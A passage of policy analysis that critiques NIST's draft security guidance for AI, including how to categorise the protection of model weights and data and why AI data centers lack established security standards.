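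NIST calls for "categorizing the security requirements" for raw data, intermediate data and model weights, but does not yet define the categories. If they depend only on the type of data, the weights of a customer-service chatbot would get the same protection as those of a model that can find flaws in power grids. Categories based on misuse risk would separate the two models, but would still not specify the attacker that each should withstand.

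There is some demand for rules made specifically for AI. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reviews widely used standards and looks for places where their assumptions about system architecture and where to enforce security fail for AI. Those standards include SP 800-53, on which NIST's overlays are based, and the Cybersecurity Framework, on which the Cyber AI Profile is based. NIST itself acknowledges in SP 800-239 that AI data centers lack established security standards, guidelines and best practices.

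None of the later documents helps much in deciding whether to train a model. The data center draft assumes that a company already has a model to protect, and the Cyber AI Profile is mostly for organizations that are adopting AI. The developer overlay could include the advice in AI 800-1 on models that rely on confidentiality, since NIST plans to map controls to that document's practices. But a control such as encryption protects weights that already exist, and a company can't determine from a list of controls whether it should train a model.
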